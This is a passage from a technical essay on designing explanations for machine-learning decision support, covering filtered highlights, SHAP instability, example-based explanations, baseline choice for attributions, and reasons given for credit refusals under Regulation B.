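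The group that wrote down its own words did slightly worse than the others, and its limited input explains much of the difference. These participants named an average of only 11 different words each, while those who critiqued the highlights endorsed 52. Their ten most common choices were all positive. With so little to learn from, the filter often greyed out useful words such as "best". Asking people to correct an existing selection gave better input than asking them to make one from scratch.

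Everyone in the first experiment saw the same 20 reviews, and most of the errors were on two of them. So in the second experiment, which had 161 participants, Lai and colleagues gave some of them a random sample of reviews. They also built a single filter from the majority opinion of the people who had critiqued highlights in the first experiment, so the new participants had no extra work. The program was wrong on half of the reviews in both experiments.

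| Random sample of reviews | Original highlights | Filtered highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Wrong predictions that people accepted | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Right predictions that people accepted | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Highlighted words that support the correct label, program wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |
| Highlighted words that support the correct label, program right | 77.7% | 79.2% |

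The paper does not report how many right predictions people accepted, but that number can be calculated from its figures for total reliance and over-reliance. People rejected more of the wrong predictions and no more of the right ones. This matters because over-reliance can also fall when people become more suspicious of all predictions, as the therapists who read counterfactual explanations did.

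Lai and colleagues think the change in the highlights may explain the gain. When the program was wrong, the filter removed more of the words that pointed to the wrong label, which raised the share of highlights supporting the correct label from 35.9% to 43.5%. Most highlights still supported the wrong label, so participants must also have relied on the text of the review.

The filter's benefit depends on the cases. When other participants in the second experiment judged the 20 reviews from the first, the filter did not significantly improve their accuracy, which tended to fall. The program was also wrong far more often than it would be in normal use. If it were right 85% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the experiment, the filter would raise their accuracy from about 88% to 91%, a gain of 3 points instead of 7.

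### When the filter hides a bad reason

Suppose a lender's model gives weight to the applicant's postcode, and a panel of loan officers names income, debts and payment history as the features that matter for judging risk. The filter learns from their answers to treat postcode as irrelevant and greys it out. An officer now sees three sensible reasons for a refusal that depended partly on where the applicant lives. The filter makes the model look better than it is because it follows the officers' own good judgment about what should matter.

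In the film experiment, greying out bad reasons, such as the word "to" highlighted in red, did no harm because participants could read the whole review and judge for themselves. A loan officer cannot tell from an application whether the applicant will repay, so the model's reasons are among the few things the officer can check. The same filter is therefore riskier in lending than in the film experiment.

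Lai and colleagues acknowledge a tension between selection and faithfulness and call for research on what users may miss. They suggest greying out items instead of hiding them or, where faithfulness is critical, keeping the full explanation and marking it up. Both of their experiments used greying out, so they provide no evidence that removing items altogether would help. Removal might even undo the benefit, because a grey word still shows that the program gave weight to something people consider irrelevant, and they suggest that this contrast may itself help people notice errors.

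Some faithfulness may be worth giving up. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a useful explanation must reflect the model's reasoning accurately, and that accuracy must carry over to the user's understanding. A perfectly faithful list of forty attributions may fail the second requirement. But filtering by relevance does not guarantee understanding either. Participants in both film experiments said they understood the program better with filtered highlights, but nobody tested their understanding.

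A better design would show that the model and the panel disagree about the postcode. The display could mark the postcode with a note that the model used it but loan officers consider it irrelevant. This requires no new data, since the filter already has to predict which features the officers would reject.

A designer can also avoid the conflict by choosing understandable features before training the model. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and one about detecting smokers from medical measurements. For each dataset, they shortlisted eight or nine informative features, then trained one model on the five that people understood best and another on the five most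 informative. For detecting smokers, the first model used age and weight in place of the second model's enzyme level and serum creatinine.

The resulting explanations mention all five features the model used. They give the reasons for the prediction first, then add a clause with the reasons against it. Sixty people compared pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. They chose the version with understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the medical data. Other participants rated explanations one at a time, and their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. Rossberg and colleagues did not measure whether anyone understood the model or made better decisions.

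They conclude that using understandable features reduces accuracy almost not at all, which is true relative to the other five-feature model. On the medical data, however, a model with all 24 features reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on smokers and non-smokers) of 83%, while both five-feature models reached about 75%. The settings were not identical, but a gap of that size suggests that limiting the explanation to five features lowered accuracy. There was no such loss on the telephone data.

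### When the same case gets two different lists

All of these methods assume that the software gives one ranking for a case, but with sampled Shapley values the ranking may change from run to run. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the software several times on the same model and the same people. For one loan applicant, the model predicted bad credit with a probability of 94%. One run ranked the loan amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three factors, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. An applicant trying to improve his chances would have received entirely different advice from each run.

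That applicant is an extreme case. Over five runs, none of his features reached the top three more than three times, whereas the typical applicant in the same dataset had three features that did so at least four times. Results also varied greatly between datasets. The table compares pairs of runs for a neural network, using a random sample of 100 people to fill in absent features:

| Dataset | Features | Top feature differs | Set of top three differs |
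|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

Of the five kinds of model tested, this network had the highest rates for the set of three. The list could be unstable even when the prediction was confident. On the two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did.

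The attributions were nearly identical across runs by a standard distance measure. But when several features have similar attributions, a tiny change can reorder them. The applicant's top four had median attributions of 0.055, 0.050, 0.042 and 0.038. In the lending example with eight contributions, the third item is +0.5 and the next two are −0.4. If sampling error changed one of these three by a little more than 0.1, a reason in the applicant's favour could replace a reason against him. The visible total would then fall from about +2.1 to about +1.2, with no change in the model.

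Decision trees allow exact methods that need no random sample. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which studies models that estimate what students have learned, used such a method and found nearly identical rankings across random seeds. But it ranked features over whole datasets, where variation between individual students averages out, so it does not show that the top three features for a single student would be equally stable.

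For other models, a larger reference sample helps. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed in 49% of comparisons with a sample of 100 people and in 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using the entire training set removed the disagreement. Larger samples take more computing time, however. Even with the smaller sample, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours to explain 9,000 cases once, or roughly 10 seconds per case. That may be acceptable for a loan application, but less so for a ward that recomputes every patient's score every 15 minutes.

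Methods that take less computation to produce the same list every time can mislead. Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat one arbitrary result. Summarising the reference data by cluster centres also gave very consistent lists. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three items then differed from those based on the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random samples. This is partly because the clusters change what the software compares each person with.

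Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting the spread. Their sample report gives each feature's median attribution, its range of ranks and how often it reached the top three. A loan officer doesn't need all of that, so the display could show only features that made the top three in at least four of five runs. Hwang and colleagues offer this threshold as an illustration and have not validated it. For the applicant with the two conflicting lists, no feature would pass, and the display would have to show a message that no small group of factors clearly stands out.

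## Showing past cases as evidence

When no short list of factors accounts for a prediction, a display can show past cases instead. For the patient with chronic lung disease, the alert could show three earlier patients with similar values and what happened to them. A nurse can use these cases without knowing what an attribution is, but she needs to know how the software picked those three from thousands of records, because what they show depends on the selection method.

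### Ways to pick a case

| Cases shown | Question they answer | What they omit |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours: the records closest to the current case | What happened to patients like this one? | Slightly less similar patients, who may have fared differently |
| Prototypes: typical records for each outcome | What does a patient who deteriorates usually look like? | Unusual patients, and how this one differs from the typical one |
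| Influential records: training records that moved the model most | Which records does this prediction depend on? | Whether those patients resemble this one |
| Contrasting cases: the closest records with the other outcome | How different would a patient have to be for the other result? | How common such patients are |

A search for nearest neighbours needs a measure of distance. Software can compare the raw values in two records, or the numbers that a neural network computes from them just before its output. According to Poché and colleagues, distance in raw values reflects the data more than the model. Distance in the network's numbers shows which cases the model treats as alike, but the user may misread the reason. If two objects are both red and round, a user may assume that the model matched them by colour when it used shape. Either search returns a nearest record even when no record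 is close, so the display should show how similar each case is.

The model doesn't include the lung patient's diagnosis, so her nearest neighbours by either measure would be people with fast breathing and low oxygen saturation, whether or not they have lung disease.

Prototypes work best when cases with the same outcome look alike. Typical examples can confuse people when a class varies a lot, as Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) note in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*. For example, patients can deteriorate from infection, bleeding or heart failure, and no single record is typical of all three. Some methods therefore add "criticisms", which are records that the prototypes represent poorly.

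For contrasting cases, "the other outcome" can mean that the model's prediction was different or that the patient's actual outcome was different. Cases with a different prediction show where the model switches between alert and no alert. Cases with a different actual outcome are possible counter-evidence, because the same prediction would have been wrong for a similar patient. Close contrasting cases can be hard to find among real records, especially in a small dataset.

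### What an influence function estimates

The direct way to measure a training record's influence is to delete it, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for every record usually takes too long. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. For a training record *j* and a case *t*, the formula is:

influence(*j*, *t*) = −∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*j*)

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on one record. The term ∇L(*j*) describes how the loss on record *j* changes with the model's parameters, and therefore which way that record pulls them. H describes how sharply the average loss over all training records curves, and its inverse shows how far the parameters would move given the pull of the other records. ∇L(*t*) converts that movement into a change in the loss on case *t*. A positive influence means that giving record *j* more weight would make the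 model worse on case *t*. Deleting *j* from *n* training records changes the loss on that case by about −influence/*n*.

Suppose a very simple model predicts the same hospital stay for everyone, 5 days, which is the average of 100 past patients. If the loss is half the squared error, ∇L is the prediction minus the actual stay, and H is 1. One past patient stayed 25 days, and a new patient turns out to stay 4. The influence is −(5 − 4) × (5 − 25) = 20, so deleting the 25-day record should lower the loss for the new patient by about 20/100, from 0.5 to 0.3. Retraining without that record gives an average of 4.8 days and a loss of 0.32, so the estimate is close. But nobody knows at the time of the decision how long the new patient will stay, so a display would have to show the effect on the prediction instead, which here is a drop from 5 days to 4.8.

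The 25-day patient is influential because he is unusual. Records with a high loss have more influence, so a list of influential records may contain many outliers and data errors. Such a list helps an engineer clean the data, but it gives a nurse little to compare her patient with. Estimates of influence can also be unreliable for deep neural networks, whose loss does not have the simple bowl shape that the formula assumes. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a design kit for explanations aimed at people without technical training, includes similar, typical and counterfactual examples among its twelve forms of explanation, but not influential records.

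### Three neighbours out of ten

Suppose the ward's model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and the software finds the ten most similar past patients. Six of them deteriorated, including the three most similar, and four remained stable. If the display shows only the three most similar, the nurse has no sign that four of the ten remained stable.

The three closest patients may deserve more weight, but their agreement is weak evidence. Six of the ten patients deteriorated, so even if similarity within this group had nothing to do with the outcome, the closest three would all have deteriorated one time in six (6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8).

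The interface can supply the missing information with a line beside the three cases: "6 of the 10 most similar patients deteriorated." Replacing one of the three with a stable patient would show that exceptions exist but not how many, and showing one patient of each kind would suggest an even split. The proportion also depends on how many patients are counted, since four of the five most similar deteriorated. The designer should therefore set the group size in advance and not pick the one that makes the result look most decisive.

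The hidden cases may be the most useful. If three of the four stable patients had chronic lung disease, opening their records would give the nurse the explanation the model lacks.

Suresh and colleagues built a display of this kind for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Their model sorts single heartbeats into four types. The interface shows how all the nearest neighbours divide among these types, and users can overlay the individual heartbeats to compare them. Fourteen physicians thought aloud while using this interface and another that showed feature importance. When the model was wrong, physicians using feature importance often went back on their first assessment and looked for something in the heartbeat to justify the prediction. With the neighbours, they could judge whether a split arose because the heartbeat was ambiguous or because the model had failed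 to learn the difference between types. The neighbour interface also let them edit the heartbeat and rerun the model, so the neighbours were only part of the help they had.

### An experiment where past cases helped

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared showing people past cases with showing them feature attributions. Half of the 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's prediction. Eight of these predictions came with feature attributions and eight with the two nearest training cases. Each training case was shown with the model's prediction for it and the correct answer.

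| Correct answers | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone, on these cases | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person with feature explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with past cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Participants did more than copy the neighbours' correct answers, which would have given them only 63% and 60%. The gain from past cases over working alone was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07). Chen and colleagues call these statistics exploratory because the sample was small. Most participants also had experience with machine learning.

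The paper's breakdown of the decisions shows where past cases did better than feature explanations. Adding up both tasks gives these totals:

| Correct decisions | Feature explanations | Past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (130 decisions) | 114 | 114 |
| Model wrong (78 decisions) | 16 | 34 |

Participants did equally well with past cases and feature explanations when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did better with past cases, mostly when the model had also been wrong about both neighbours. Compared with working alone, past cases raised accuracy when the model was right and left it about the same when the model was wrong, whereas feature explanations lowered it when the model was wrong. In 23 decisions, participants with past cases saw a wrong prediction beside two wrong neighbours, and they answered correctly in 20. In the other 55 decisions with a wrong prediction, they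 were correct in only 14. Two wrong neighbours never appeared beside a right prediction in this experiment, so they always indicated an error, but a larger set of cases would probably include some false alarms.

Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra model errors in the experiment, so the model was wrong more often than in normal use. On new data, it was right 80.8% of the time for income and 75.4% for professions. If participants responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, those shown past cases would be right about 81% and 76% of the time, compared with about 73% on both tasks for those shown feature explanations. People shown past cases would therefore be about as accurate as the model alone.

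### An experiment where they made wrong advice harder to resist

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify the bird species in 12 photographs, with a reference picture for each species. Participants gave an answer, saw the model's suggestion and could then change their answer. The model was right on seven of the 12 photographs. One group saw only the model's suggestion. The other groups also saw either the pixels that mattered most to the suggestion, the two most similar training photographs, or those two photographs with the important pixels marked.

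| Average result | Suggestion only | Features | Past cases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Final accuracy | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |

When Casolin and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw past cases, they found that these participants accepted correct advice significantly more often than those who saw features alone, but rejected wrong advice significantly less often than those who saw only the suggestion. The two effects nearly cancelled out in final accuracy.

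The results probably differ mainly because the past cases came with different information. In the 2023 experiment, each neighbour came with the model's prediction and the correct answer, so participants could see how the model had done on two similar cases. Casolin and colleagues left out both labels to avoid giving one group extra information. Their participants saw only two photographs of birds that looked like the one in question, with nothing to show that the model might have confused them.

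For ten of the 12 photographs, both neighbours belonged to the species that the model had suggested, even though the model was wrong on five. The software had searched for neighbours using the network's own numbers, so if the network mistakes one species for another, the search can return pictures of the wrong species that look like confirmation. A second part of the experiment, in which participants had to guess the model's answer from the explanation alone, supports this account. When the model was wrong and both neighbours matched its answer, people shown past cases guessed that answer correctly more often than people shown features, by 34 percentage points. The photographs conveyed the model's answer without helping people see that it was wrong.

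Other differences between the experiments may have contributed. Chen and colleagues had participants think aloud while using the explanations, which may have made them look more carefully, and their study had no group that saw only the prediction. Neither experiment varied only the labels, so the labels are a plausible but untested explanation for the difference in results. Even so, a designer who has the outcomes of past cases should show them alongside the model's original predictions.

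### Typical examples after a mistake

The cases the software picks also affect what people think of a system. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) tested two kinds of example with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program tries to recognise what people draw. Normative examples show typical drawings of a class, while comparative examples show similar drawings from other classes.

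When the program failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative examples felt they understood it better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve users' opinions, possibly because they sometimes exposed the program's limits. The first result is welcome in a game but a reason for caution in decision support, because these users thought more highly of a program that had just failed. Comparative examples may make a program look less impressive but be more useful to someone deciding whether to believe its prediction.

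### Adjusting past cases to fit the current one

Past cases are hard to use when they differ from the current one in several ways. Estate agents and valuers handle this by finding similar houses that have sold, called comparables, and adjusting each sale price for the differences, for example by a fixed amount per square foot. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to model predictions.

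Fixed rates work badly when an extra square foot matters more in a small house than in a large one. Zhang and colleagues therefore move from the comparable to the house in question in small steps and take each price change from the model's own predictions. The software tries to keep the steps faithful to the model while changing few attributes at a time, changing each attribute only once, avoiding reversals and keeping the steps even. Here is one comparable from their interface:

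| Step | Change in price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sale price | | $600,000 |
| Floor area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to the centre from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

(The $100 difference is due to rounding.) A second comparable sold for $710,000, or $662,300 after adjustment. The interface averages the two, giving slightly more weight to the more similar house, which gives an estimate of $620,200.

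The steps also let a user question adjustments that a single adjusted price would hide. Moving a house 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to the centre should hardly add $44,800 to its price. The adjustment may accurately reflect the model and still be a poor guide to what houses cost.

In the main user study, 330 people recruited online estimated house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of four displays: plain comparables, comparables with a regression line fitted to them, comparables adjusted at fixed rates, or comparables adjusted in steps. Participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Those who saw the stepwise adjustments made smaller errors than the other groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). Errors also fell when people saw two comparables instead of one, but rose again between three and four. All four displays included comparables,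 so the study did not test whether showing past cases is better than showing none.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier watched 25 students use the displays. With plain comparables, some students based their estimate on only the closest one or two. One noticed that the model had underpredicted the price of every comparable and raised their own estimate above the model's. Chen and colleagues' participants benefited from using a track record in the same way. Several students found the full sequence of steps overwhelming and kept it collapsed. One stopped opening it after a few practice cases convinced him that the adjustments were sound.

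Five property professionals liked the stepwise changes because they resembled their own work. But one warned that the houses in between are hypothetical and have no market price, so basing further adjustments on them could add uncertainty. Another thought a very large adjustment was a sign that the comparable was badly chosen. On a ward, the method could adjust a predicted risk this way, but not an actual outcome, because a past patient either deteriorated or did not.

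The method also requires someone to choose the comparables first. In the example, the estimate is $570,700 using only the first house and $662,300 using only the second. The choice of comparable can therefore change the estimate by more than $90,000, even after every adjustment.

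## Choosing the baseline

Every feature attribution depends on a choice of baseline, much as a house valuation depends on which comparable house the valuer picks. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili et al., 2021) gives the example of a loan applicant whose number of children adds 22 percentage points to the estimated chance of approval. The figure does not show whether the applicant has more or fewer children than other people. That depends on the reference cases in the software, which the applicant cannot identify from reading "+22%".

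### The arithmetic of a comparison

For a linear model, the attribution of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = βᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the feature's weight, *x*ᵢ is the person's value and *b*ᵢ is the baseline value. The prediction for the person is a constant plus the sum of all the βᵢ*x*ᵢ, and the prediction for the baseline is the same constant plus the sum of all the βᵢ*b*ᵢ. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the constant and leaves the sum of the attributions. In models that are not linear, Shapley values also add up to the difference between the two predictions.

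Geada and colleagues use a model that adds up four inputs to show how much the baseline matters. For the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model predicts 10.

| Input | Value | Attribution against 0 | Attribution against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | −4 |
| B | 2 | +2 | −3 |
| C | 3 | +3 | −2 |
| D | 4 | +4 | −1 |
| **Sum** | **10** | **+10** | **−10** |
| Prediction at the baseline | | 0 | 20 |

With a baseline of zeros, every input raises the output and D matters most, while with an average baseline of 5, every input lowers the output and A matters most. A display with room for one item would therefore show a different input with the opposite sign, even though the model and the case are the same. Geada and colleagues used 100 random points between 0 and 10 instead of exactly 5, and got −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. These are not whole numbers because the random points did not average exactly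 5 on any input.

Zero is a sensible baseline for this model because adding zero is the same as leaving an input out. In other models, zero can be an arbitrary choice. In their survey of Shapley value methods, Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender has an attribution of 0 if the programmer codes men as 0, but −10 if the programmer codes men as 1 and women as 0, even though both versions make the same predictions. Using the average as the baseline removes the discrepancy, but the average person is then half male and half female, which matches nobody in the data.

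Software often compares a case with many reference cases instead of one. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) shows that the resulting attribution is the average of the attributions computed against each reference case. This average can hide large differences. Suppose a model adds 1.2 points for each breath per minute, and a patient breathes 20 times a minute. If half of the reference patients breathe 14 times a minute and half 26 times, the attribution is +7.2 against the first half and −7.2 against the second, which averages to zero. Breathing rate would drop off the list even though the patient differs from every reference patient by six breaths a minute. Herren and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the SHAP software chooses a reference distribution, if only by accepting the default.

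### Five baselines for one patient

The patient with chronic lung disease has an oxygen saturation of 90%. Assume that a linear model adds 2 points of risk for each percentage point of saturation below the baseline. The other figures in this table are also invented:

| Baseline | Saturation at the baseline | Attribution of her 90% | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all patients in the hospital | 94% | +8 | How she differs from a typical inpatient |
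| Average of patients with chronic lung disease | 91% | +2 | How she differs from people with her condition |
| Her own reading last month | 90% | 0 | What has changed |
| Lower limit of the normal range | 95% | +10 | How far she is from healthy values |
| Patients just below the alert threshold | 93% | +6 | What separates her from patients who set off no alert |

A population-average baseline requires no knowledge of the patient and is the same for everyone, so staff can compare attributions between patients. However, the average member of the population may be unhealthy. Most people in a hospital are ill, so a patient who matches their average oxygen saturation of 94% gets an attribution of zero, even though 94% is below the normal range.

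**Matched subgroup.** Comparing a person with similar people removes known differences that nobody can change. Chen and colleagues give the example of explaining an older man's risk of death relative to other older men. But a subgroup's average can make harm look normal. For example, dust in a quarry might reduce the workers' average lung capacity to 15% below that of other people their age. A worker with that average capacity would have an attribution of zero, and a doctor reading the display might conclude that his lungs were fine.

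A baseline drawn from similar people hides the effect of the features used to match them. If a lender compares each applicant only with others from the same postcode, the applicant's postcode is always identical to the baseline, so its attribution is zero however heavily the model weights it. The designer should therefore list the matched features beside the explanation. Narrow groups also contain fewer people, which makes their averages less reliable.

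**The person's own history** is the most informative baseline for the lung patient, and the one the Brisbane clinicians wanted. The stroke therapists had no such history, so they used the unaffected arm instead. Comparing a patient with a recent reading can hide a slow decline. If another patient's saturation has fallen by half a percentage point a month from 96% to 90%, the attribution is +1 against last month's reading and +12 against last year's. A display that compares patients with themselves should give the date of the earlier reading and preferably show the trend. It also needs another baseline for new patients.

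The baseline can be the **clinical normal range**, which clinicians know and which does not depend on who is in the hospital. However, the formula needs a single number, and the attribution depends on which number is chosen. A respiratory rate of 26 has an attribution of 7.2 points against the upper limit of 20 and 12 points against the midpoint of 16. The range may also be wrong for the patient. Fraccaro, Vigo and colleagues (2018) note in *Presentation of laboratory test results in patient portals* that people with long-term illnesses often have results slightly outside the population range, and that only large deviations are likely to matter for them.

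A patient's personal target can conflict with the standard range. Zikmund-Fisher, Exe and Witteman (2014), in *Numeracy and Literacy Independently Predict Patients’ Ability to Identify Out-of-Range Test Results*, asked people to imagine that they had diabetes and were trying to keep their haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, below 7%. Their imagined previous result of 6.8% met this goal but was above the standard range of 3.8% to 6.4%.

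**Cases just across the decision threshold.** A refused loan applicant usually wants to know what separates him from people who were accepted. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) argues that comparing him with the whole population can mislead him, because a feature that contributed to the refusal may look like a point in his favour. For example, if his oldest account is six years old, its age looks like a strength next to the average applicant's four years, but a weakness next to the nine years of accepted applicants in a similar financial position.

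Albini and colleagues therefore use a separate baseline for each applicant, which in their tests consisted of 100 similar cases on the other side of the threshold. They also add the direction in which each value would have to move, because attributions alone do not give it. An applicant with no credit cards and one with nine might both lose points for the number of cards, but they need opposite advice. On three public datasets, this baseline outperformed the alternatives on a score that Albini and colleagues devised to measure how well an explanation points to changes that would reverse the decision. Software calculates the score, so it does not show whether applicants would understand the advice or could follow it.

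Using this kind of baseline assumes that the model's threshold is correct. If the model requires older accounts than it should, the comparison wrongly presents the age of the applicant's accounts as a shortcoming. Because each applicant has a different baseline, an auditor also cannot compare two applicants' lists to check whether the lender treated them alike.

Designers can also compare everyone with an extreme case. Geada and colleagues suggest that a "perfect candidate" makes explanations easy for non-technical users to grasp, because each item shows how far the applicant falls short and how much that lowers the score. When they used the cheapest price in the data as the baseline for a model of Californian house prices, nearly all attributions were positive. A random sample, cluster centres and the full training set of 16,512 records gave explanations that were similar to each other but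 very different from those produced by the extreme baseline. The drawback of a perfect candidate for loan applicants is that almost everything becomes a shortfall, so an excellent payment history would show up as a small negative number or not at all.

### When the screen and the calculation use different baselines

An alert may print a normal range beside each value but rank the values by attributions computed against a different baseline. For example, a patient's breathing rate of 19 breaths a minute is normal by the printed range of 12 to 20. If the software's reference patients average 16, the same rate adds 3.6 points and could appear among the reasons for the alert. The nurse then sees a normal value presented as a cause for concern and cannot resolve the contradiction. The simplest remedy is to use the same baseline in both places. If that is impossible, the display should label each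 one, for example "normal range 12 to 20; average on this ward 16".

When a list mixes baselines, its total no longer compares the patient with any real patient or group. For example, a designer might compare saturation with the patient's own history and everything else with the ward average. In a linear model, the attributions would then add up to the difference between this patient's score and the score of an imaginary patient with her saturation history and the ward's average pulse. Each row can still be useful on its own.

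### Giving reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the choice of baseline can determine which reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to select those reasons when a lender uses a credit scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below a group's average. The group is either applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or all applicants. Under the commentary, lenders may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either.

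These methods are the linear formula with two different baselines, since a factor's score in such a system already includes its weight. Here is an invented applicant:

| Factor | Applicant's score | Average near the threshold | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 26 | 6 | 34 | **14** |
| Credit history | 30 | 34 | 4 | 36 | 6 |
| Time at address | 10 | 20 | **10** | 16 | 6 |
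| **Total** | **60** | **80** | **20** | **86** | **26** |

The applicant's main problem is income when he is compared with all applicants, but time at address when he is compared with those who narrowly passed. This is because those who narrowly passed also have modest incomes, and passed partly because their long time at the same address earned them more points than the average applicant gets.

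Both answers are accurate and both methods are acceptable, but one answer suggests staying put for a few years and the other suggests finding a better-paid job. Neither would be enough on its own if the passing score is 78, because closing the largest gap would bring him to 70 points in one case and 74 in the other. He may not learn what the problem is, because the commentary allows the lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The commentary also doesn't require the lender to name the comparison group.

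Comparing a rejected applicant with all applicants can also fail to explain the rejection. If a lender rejects most applicants, someone who matches the average on every factor will be rejected without having a shortfall to report. Using the near-threshold group avoids this, because anyone who is rejected must be below that group's average on at least one factor.

Regulation B does not specify how many reasons a lender must give, but its commentary states that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". The commentary cites no evidence for this figure, and the experiments on how many items people can use would not settle it. A lender with three factors could list them all, so the baseline would affect only their order. With thirty factors, the baseline determines which ones the applicant hears about, and a lender could choose a baseline that keeps an awkward reason off the list.

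The commentary does prohibit lenders from leaving out a principal reason for a refusal, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. Its example is "age of automobile". So if a postcode was a principal reason, a filter would not be allowed to remove it from the refusal notice just because loan officers consider it irrelevant.

If a loan officer uses a score as decision support and refuses an applicant the score passed, the reasons for the refusal must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses after a review, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. A list of attributions from the model cannot supply the reasons that come from the officer's review.

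The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the changes concern discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The current commentary still includes both methods of selecting reasons.

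The two methods assume a system that scores each factor separately, but in a model with interactions, a factor such as income has no score of its own. The closest equivalent seems to be computing Shapley values with near-threshold applicants or all applicants as the reference cases. The commentary does not mention this approach, so a lender using it would have to show that the results are substantially similar. The individual baselines of Albini and colleagues include only applicants who resemble the one refused, so they are narrower than the near-threshold group and could produce yet another main reason.

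### How reference lines change the sense of urgency

The reference marks on a chart affect how alarming a value seems, even when no model is involved. Most patient portals show laboratory results with only the standard range for reference. In *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of also marking a danger level. They asked 1,618 American adults to imagine receiving three results, each first slightly outside the standard range and then far outside it. All participants saw the results on a horizontal line. One group's line had an extra mark labelled "Many doctors are not concerned until here". The other groups saw the standard range alone, the range with coloured categories such as "borderline high", or a colour gradient.

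Participants rated the urgency of each result from 1 to 6 and said what they would do about it. The table compares the extra mark with the standard range alone for the slightly abnormal results:

| Result | Urgency, range only | Urgency, danger level marked | Would seek urgent care, range only | Would seek urgent care, danger level marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT, a liver enzyme (80 U/L) | 4.00 | 3.08 | 55.8% | 34.7% |
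| Creatinine, a measure of kidney function (2.2 mg/dL) | 4.09 | 3.52 | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Platelets (135 × 10⁹/L) | 3.72 | 3.66 | 50.0% | 44.2% |

"Urgent care" here means contacting a doctor urgently or going to hospital. For ALT and creatinine, the mark lowered urgency significantly compared with each of the other three displays. The coloured categories did hardly any better than the range alone, so labelling a result "borderline high" apparently does little to calm people. For platelets, the mark made a significant difference only compared with the coloured categories. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suggest that the mark's effect depends on the scale. The standard range for ALT is narrow compared with the values that can occur, so a result can be well outside it and still far from dangerous. With platelets, even a fairly small departure from the range means a substantial change in risk.

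The mark did not significantly change the ratings of the extreme results, which is what a designer would want. But all three ratings were 0.10 to 0.17 points lower with the mark, so it could still slightly calm people's reactions to dangerous results.

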